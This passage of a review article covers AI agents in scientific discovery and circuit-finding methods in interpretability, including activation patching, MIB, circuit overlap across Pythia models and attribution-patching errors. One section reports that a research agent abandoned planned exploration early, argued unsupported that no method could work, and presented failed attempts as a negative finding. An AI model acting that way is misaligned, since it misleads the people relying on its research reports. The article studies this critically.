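Cang (2026), in *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, shows what this can do to an agent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol had to discover how a quantity y depends on three inputs. The true equation was

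y = 10x₁/(5 + x₁) · (1/(1 + x₂/2) + peak(x₂)) + noise

The third input has no effect. As x₂ goes from 0 to 10, y declines smoothly except for a narrow peak that covers 7% of the range. If x₁ is 40 and the peak is centred at x₂ = 6, the smooth part of the equation gives 2.22 at the centre, but the true value is 4.70. The difference is 31 times the standard deviation of the noise, so one measurement there would reveal the peak, but a measurement just outside it would show almost no trace of it.

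Each trial began with measurements at four settings, none of them in the peak. There were then 12 rounds. In each one, the agent saw all the data and its best equations so far, proposed up to three more, and chose two new settings to measure. A program ranked the equations by how well they fitted, with a penalty for every adjustable number. Over 32 trials with the peak in different places, the results were:

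| Method | Measured inside the peak | Found the equation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 1 of 32 trials | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19 of 32 trials | 7 |
| Random choice of x₂ | 82% expected | – |
| Halving the widest gap in x₂ | 32 of 32 trials | – |

Both agents did worse than random choice because they chose measurements where their equations disagreed, and so kept going back to x₂ = 0. Several smooth curves fitted the early data. They differed most near x₂ = 0, where they were steepest, and almost coincided over the rest of the range.

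Expected information gain has the same blind spot, because its calculation includes only the results that the current hypotheses predict. If they all predict 2.22 at x₂ = 6, measuring there has an expected gain of zero, even if the result would be 4.70. Computing the gain more accurately would not help. An agent that has never measured the peak also has little reason to add one to its equations. With 28 measurements, the three extra numbers for the peak's height, position and width would add about 10 points to the penalty without improving the fit. However, a single measurement at the peak's centre would add more than 900 points to the misfit of a smooth curve.

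The beekeeper who avoids all spotted bees is similarly stuck, but she skips the informative test because she expects to be stung, whereas the agent skips it because it predicts that it would learn nothing.

Cang also measured how closely each agent's choice of tests followed the disagreement among its best equations, on a scale where 1 means always testing where they differ most. GPT-6.1-Sol's median was 0.92 and Sonnet 5.5's was 0.48. Before GPT-6.1-Sol reached the peak, its three best equations typically differed by at most 0.68 standard deviations of the noise, so it was using up its budget comparing curves that were practically the same.

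With only two models, this comparison can't show that following disagreement caused the difference between them. Both models also preferred whole numbers. Sonnet 5.5 tried most of those from 0 to 10 and reached 19 of the 23 peaks that contained a whole number, but none of the nine that lay between two whole numbers. GPT-6.1-Sol made 70% of its measurements at 0 or 2. Telling the same model to follow disagreement in some trials and ignore it in others would be a more convincing test. The argument about information gain holds regardless of the model.

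As a remedy, Cang proposes that the agent first spread its measurements across the widest gaps, then concentrate on anything unexpected. Nobody has tried this with the agents, so the support is indirect. Measuring at the midpoint of the widest gap reached the peak by the sixth round in 30 of 32 trials, which would leave time to follow up. In 64 trials with Sonnet 5.5, the model found the equation in all ten trials where it measured three or more points inside the peak, but in only one of the 22 where it measured one or two. Timing explains part of this, because a strong signal in the last three rounds always came too late for the model to find the equation.

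The gap-halving rule also relied on information that a real agent would lack, namely which input carried the peak. Covering all the gaps across three inputs would take many more measurements. Random choice is a fairer comparison, because each random setting has a 7% chance of landing in the peak no matter how many irrelevant inputs there are.

Exploring the gaps is less efficient when the true explanation is already on the list, as Guo's results for random choice show. An agent could reserve part of its experimental budget for such exploration. The FOCUS algorithm, described earlier, does something similar when it returns to interventions it has rarely tried.

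### Settling on an approach too early

An agent has more ways to commit too soon when a research project has no fixed list of variables. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. For each paper, the agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and rented processors for its experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as if it had been submitted to a leading conference. They gave it scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

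One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. It tried one, saw some positive results, and dropped the others after five hours. The other question was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The agent considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and spent the rest of the project arguing that no such method could work. One of the original authors called this conclusion "a huge leap".

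The agent had rejected its ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, which could easily miss a real effect. It then collected no more data that could have corrected the mistake, like the learner who gives up on an option after one loss. When automated reviewers repeatedly said the papers weren't good enough, it added caveats and narrowed its claims. Both projects ended with less than half of the $3,000 spent.

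The evidence comes from only two projects, and the graders knew an AI had written the papers. The instructions also required a paper, which may have encouraged the agent to present failed attempts as a negative finding. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They repeated the tabular project with GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent its whole budget in just over two days, but its early decisions were still a problem because it again relied on tests that were too small.

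In the much simpler crystal experiments, agents left about half of their interventions unused in both successful and failed runs, so stopping early does not by itself explain the failures. Yang and colleagues found a clearer difference in the final equations, which mostly fitted the agent's own data in successful runs but contradicted it in failed runs.

### Prompts, limits and training

One possible fix is to make the agent check its equations against its data before it answers. In systems of four variables, GPT-5-mini's correct predictions rose from 48% to 60% with this check, but with about 50 systems, the gain could be due to chance. The check wouldn't have helped in Cang's trials before the agents reached the peak, because the smooth curves fitted all the data collected up to then.

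Instructions can change which experiments an agent runs. Liu and colleagues wrote a five-step procedure for three models that had never run a controlled experiment unprompted. With the procedure, the models ran between 2.7 and 4.5 controlled experiments per episode and named exactly the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of systems. GPT-6 Astra, which runs controlled experiments without being told to, was right every time, but two other models that also do so were right only 60% and 53% of the time. Running controlled experiments is therefore not enough, because the agent also has to test every candidate cause on a large enough sample.

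Kirgis and colleagues had less success with instructions. After pilot runs in which agents explored too little, they required at least 48 hours of exploration, but a second AI could waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. Both agents still rejected their ideas too quickly.

Limiting how many cases the agent could buy at once worked better than most prompts. When Liu and colleagues imposed a cap, the agent's success rate rose from 21% to 64%, and the share of episodes with a controlled experiment rose from 22% to 73%. The best cap was seven cases, close to the number they had calculated a typical controlled experiment would need. The cap therefore made a decision the agent would otherwise have had to make, and a laboratory studying an unfamiliar system may not know the right number.

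There is less evidence on training. Cooper and Velasquez trained a small language model on comparisons between experiments, and without being told to, it learned to direct 99.8% of its interventions at the direct causes of colliders. This strategy is sensible because varying those causes separately shows how much each one contributes. A standard reinforcement learning method with the same rewards had an average error more than three times their model's median error. But their model started with the causal graph, so it never had to check its list of hypotheses.

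Newer general-purpose models may also be improving without special training of this kind. On harder systems, Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 91% of the time and the older but larger Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 36%, although each faced a different set of 11 systems. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score is impressive compared with the other models' results, but the simple statistical procedure did almost as well, and the agent knew every relevant variable from the start. Training on many systems of this sort would reward an agent for distinguishing between hypotheses it already has. To learn to look beyond those hypotheses, it would probably also need practice on systems like Cang's, where nothing in the early data indicates what is missing.

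## Interventions inside neural networks: how the comparison prompt shapes the circuit found

Language models are unusually easy to experiment on because researchers can read every internal value, change any of them, and rerun the same prompt as often as they like. Many researchers use such experiments to look for a circuit, the parts of the model that produce a particular behaviour.

The parts are usually attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and MLP blocks, which process the information held at each word. Each part takes its input from a shared running total and adds its output to it, so the causal graph is known from the start. Researchers still have to find out which connections in the graph matter for the behaviour, and even a model with 410 million parameters, which is small by current standards, has about 80,000 of them.

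### Activation patching

A common test task is to finish a sentence such as "Nick and John went out, and Nick gave a nail to". The model should answer "John", the person who receives the object. To find the parts responsible, researchers use activation patching:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and save its internal values.
2. Run it on an altered sentence, such as "Nick and John went out, and Bob gave a nail to", and save those values too. Nick and John are now equally good answers.
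3. Run the original sentence again, but replace one component's value with its value from the altered run. Let the model recalculate everything that comes after.
4. Measure how much the output changes, for instance in the model's score for "John" minus its score for "Nick".

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, by putting a value from the original run into the altered one. The two directions can give different answers. Suppose two components both help to produce "John":

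| How the model uses them | Spoil one in the original run | Restore one in the altered run |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | No change | "John" returns |
| Both are needed | "John" is lost | No change |

These are the "any" and "all" rules of the blicket machine. A researcher who patches one component at a time in only one direction will miss one of them. The case in the first row occurs in real models. When researchers disable an important attention head, other heads sometimes compensate by contributing more.

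### Changing the names or their order

The result also depends on the altered sentence. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, give eight altered versions of each sentence in this task. Three of them work like this:

| Version | Sentence | Repeated name | Where it first appears | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nick and John went out, and Nick gave a nail to | Nick | First | John |
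| New names | Max and Fred went out, and Max gave a nail to | Max | First | Fred |
| New order | John and Nick went out, and Nick gave a nail to | Nick | Second | John |
| New giver | Nick and John went out, and John gave a nail to | John | Second | Nick |

A model might have one component that stores the repeated name and another that stores whether that name came first or second. If the comparison prompt uses new names, the position component has the same value in both runs, so patching it changes nothing, and the researcher will find only the name component. If the prompt uses the same names in a new order, the researcher will find only the position component. Patching in "second" makes the model avoid the second name, which is John in the original sentence, so it may answer "Nick" even though "John" is right in both sentences. Changing the giver could reveal both components.

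Real models may not divide the work so neatly, but in any model, patching cannot detect a component that has the same value in both runs, however much the model relies on it.

Mueller and colleagues therefore say that the altered input largely defines the task. In their example, swapping a name for a random one changes the task from producing the right name to choosing it over a random name. The sentence about Bob and the original both call for a person's name, so comparing them leaves out whatever makes the model predict a name at all. The benchmark fixes the altered versions of every example in advance so that competing methods are tested on the same task.

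### Values the model would never produce

Some researchers replace a component's value with zero or its average across prompts, instead of its value on an altered sentence. The model may never produce either value. For example, if a component's value is 4 on half the prompts and 6 on the other half, it is never 0 or the average, 5. Later parts of the model may respond to such a value in ways they otherwise never would, and the researcher could mistake this for evidence about the component's normal role.

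The benchmark uses values from an altered sentence because they avoid this problem, but they can still create unnatural combinations. For example, after a patch from the sentence about Max and Fred, one component indicates that Max is the repeated name while the rest of the model processes a sentence about Nick and John.

The choice of replacement has a large effect on the scores. The benchmark measures how much a circuit's behavior differs from the full model's, where 0 is perfect and random circuits score about 0.75. For GPT-2 on the giving task, one search method scored 0.29 with averages and 0.03 with values from altered sentences. Mueller and colleagues point out that altered sentences have an advantage here because the test also uses values from them. They also tried the method on a model trained to contain a known circuit, where averages were slightly better at identifying the true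 connections (0.78 against 0.73, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). This is only one model, but the result suggests that much of the advantage of altered sentences on GPT-2 comes from using them in both the search and the test.

### Many circuits for one task

The original prompts can also affect which circuit is found, even when the task stays the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) varied only how common the words were. The original prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. In the altered prompt, random words replace the repeated five, so the model has no pattern to continue.

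The words came from four frequency bands, from rarer to more common, and from a mixture of all four. The models were five sizes of Pythia, a family of open research models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. A program called ACDC patched each model's connections one at a time and dropped those that made little difference. Running it on three samples of prompts for each set of words in each model produced 75 circuits.

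The table shows how much pairs of circuits overlapped, as the share of all the connections in either circuit that appeared in both:

| Model size | Same band, different samples | Different bands |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 79.5% | 76.3% |
| 410 million | 44.6% | 43.0% |
| 1.4 billion | 38.5% | 36.6% |

In the largest model, a circuit extracted with rare words and one extracted with common words differ in most of their connections. Circuits extracted with two samples from the same frequency band differ almost as much, so most of the variation has nothing to do with word frequency. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the model copies rare words in its own way.

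Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the remaining differences matter. In the largest model, the connections shared by all five sets of words recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the connections found for just one set raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that set and by 73 points on the others. Connections specialised for rare words should have helped much less with common ones. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared for at least three of the five sets recovered nearly all the accuracy.

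They also checked that their tests could detect separate mechanisms by training small models to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. In six of these models, disabling the attention heads damaged only the copying, and disabling the MLP blocks damaged only the memorised answers. Circuits for the two cues overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated samples with the same cue, and connections specific to one cue did not help with the other.

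The researchers also moved a model's internal state from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. The four larger models then gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within one. These results are for the layer where swapping worked best, which was usually near the end of the model. The model may already have computed the answer by then, so the swaps show that it stores answers in the same form across bands, but they are weaker evidence of how it computes them.

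There was also a small sign of specialisation, as the connections found for one band helped that band 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points more than the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to the replacement values, because it vanished when they used zeros and was not statistically significant when they used averages. That explanation is doubtful. With zeros, the three largest models could hardly do the task, which left little to measure. With averages, the advantage in those models was larger, at 5 to 7 points, but noisier. Some specialisation may therefore be real, though it would be small compared with what the bands share.

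A second task, choosing "is" or "are" to match a noun, gave similar results. Both experiments changed the prompt's words but kept its form, and changing the form may matter more. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues, who traced a circuit for each sentence in the giving task and found that the circuits fell into families according to the sentence's template, including the order of the names. The circuit found can therefore depend on the prompts used to find it. Nobody tested whether a circuit from one family works on another family's sentences, so it remains unclear whether the model uses different mechanisms for them.

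### Several explanations for the same results

Even if circuits work on one another's prompts, that doesn't show what they compute. In the giving task, a model could choose the name that appears only once or choose someone other than the giver. Both rules give the right answer for every sentence in the table above. The sentence about Bob distinguishes them, because the first rule allows "Bob" and the second doesn't.

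Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a study in which Méloux and colleagues looked for such alternatives in networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough to check every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network under intervention. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size.

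The result from the tiny networks goes further than the finding about word frequency. Bayat Makou and colleagues found many sets of connections that appear to carry out one computation, whereas the experiments on the tiny networks determined neither the connections nor the computation. The two findings are compatible because the copying experiments give good reason to think that the model treats rare and common words alike, but don't rule out every other account of how it copies.

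These results also don't show whether the model has several routes to the answer or ACDC finds different parts of one route. Removing a circuit cut accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to less than half a percent in the rest, so no complete second route lay outside any of the circuits, but several routes could still share essential components. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that researchers would have to disable several circuits in a targeted way to find out.

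### Interventional results in counterfactual words

A researcher who patches a head and sees the answer change learns what that intervention does on the prompts tested. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that papers often describe such results as if they answered counterfactual questions. For example, an author may write that the model would not have answered "John" without this head, or that the head is "the mechanism".

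Joshi and colleagues classified 186 claims from 50 papers by the strength of the method and the strength of the wording. In 53.5% of the claims that could be scored, the wording could suggest more than the method supported. Commonly, these claims described a patching result in counterfactual language. The 53.5% figure depends heavily on how one reads a few words. The researchers count "encodes" and "the circuit" as counterfactual, though an author may mean only "the circuit we found", and they ignore hedges elsewhere in the paper. When they stopped counting claims that rested only on such conventional phrases, the share fell to 47%. Language models did most of the classification and agreed only moderately, and the papers were not a random sample.

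To show what a counterfactual claim would need, the paper takes a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and asks what it would have answered if its fifth layer had held the values it holds for "The Colosseum is in". The paper applies the three steps for counterfactuals from the first section and argues that standard patching performs only the second, changing the variable, because it lacks a model of which background factors stay fixed.

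That would be true of a patient, whose background factors nobody can observe. It is less convincing for one layer of a network on one prompt, because the researcher has all the equations and nothing is hidden once the prompt is known. Running the same prompt again with the new values therefore shows what the model would have answered. Joshi and colleagues list it as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in these models.

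Their warning applies more clearly to averages. Like the treatment in the first section's model B, a component can matter every time and still have an average effect of zero, if patching it helps on half of the prompts and hurts equally on the other half. Here, however, the researcher can detect this by checking each prompt's result.

Claims about concepts need more evidence. The Colosseum values differ from the Eiffel Tower values in more than location, since one building is an amphitheatre and the other a tower. To claim that the model would have output "Rome" if it had represented the tower as being there, a researcher would have to isolate the part of the values that represents location, change only that part, and get the expected answers for many landmarks. To show that a circuit is the only one, the researcher also has to look for alternatives and rule them out, however many patches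 on the first circuit succeed.

### Checking a circuit

The most common check is to test a circuit on prompts that weren't used to find it. The benchmark keeps one set of test sentences private, with names and objects that don't appear in the public sets. Bayat Makou and colleagues also compared each circuit with 100 random ones of the same size, and every circuit outperformed all 100.

The test result also depends on which connections researchers keep. Many keep everything that a chosen component sends out, even if the circuit includes only one of its connections, so a circuit can pass because of connections that aren't in it. In the largest Pythia model, keeping all of this output raised the accuracy of the connections common to all the word sets by 85 percentage points.

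Repeating the search shows which connections are stable. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe a contest entry in which some connections seemed to help on one sample of prompts and hurt on another. The designers resampled the data many times and removed the connections whose effect kept changing sign. Together with two other changes, this gave results close to a leading method's on most tests but much worse on one (0.45 against 0.14, where 0 is best).

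Patching every component separately takes too long in a large model, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates the effects from the slope of the output score. These estimates can be wrong. Suppose the score is 3a − a², where a is a component's value, and a patch would raise a from 0 to 2. The slope at 0 is 3, so the estimate is 3 × 2 = 6, but the true change is only 2 because the curve bends. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, calculate how large the error from this bending could be relative to the estimate. Here the ratio is 4/6, or about 0.67, which is a reason to correct the estimate or run the real patch. They find that most of the error arises in the later parts of the network, so inspecting the component alone won't reveal it.

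None of these checks is a substitute for testing the circuit with a different type of altered sentence. The benchmark's private sentences have new names, but its circuit tests still compare them with the same type of altered version, in which a third person does the giving. A pass therefore shows only that the circuit works with new names under the same type of comparison. To learn whether it also handles a change in the order of the names, a researcher has to patch with sentences that change the order.
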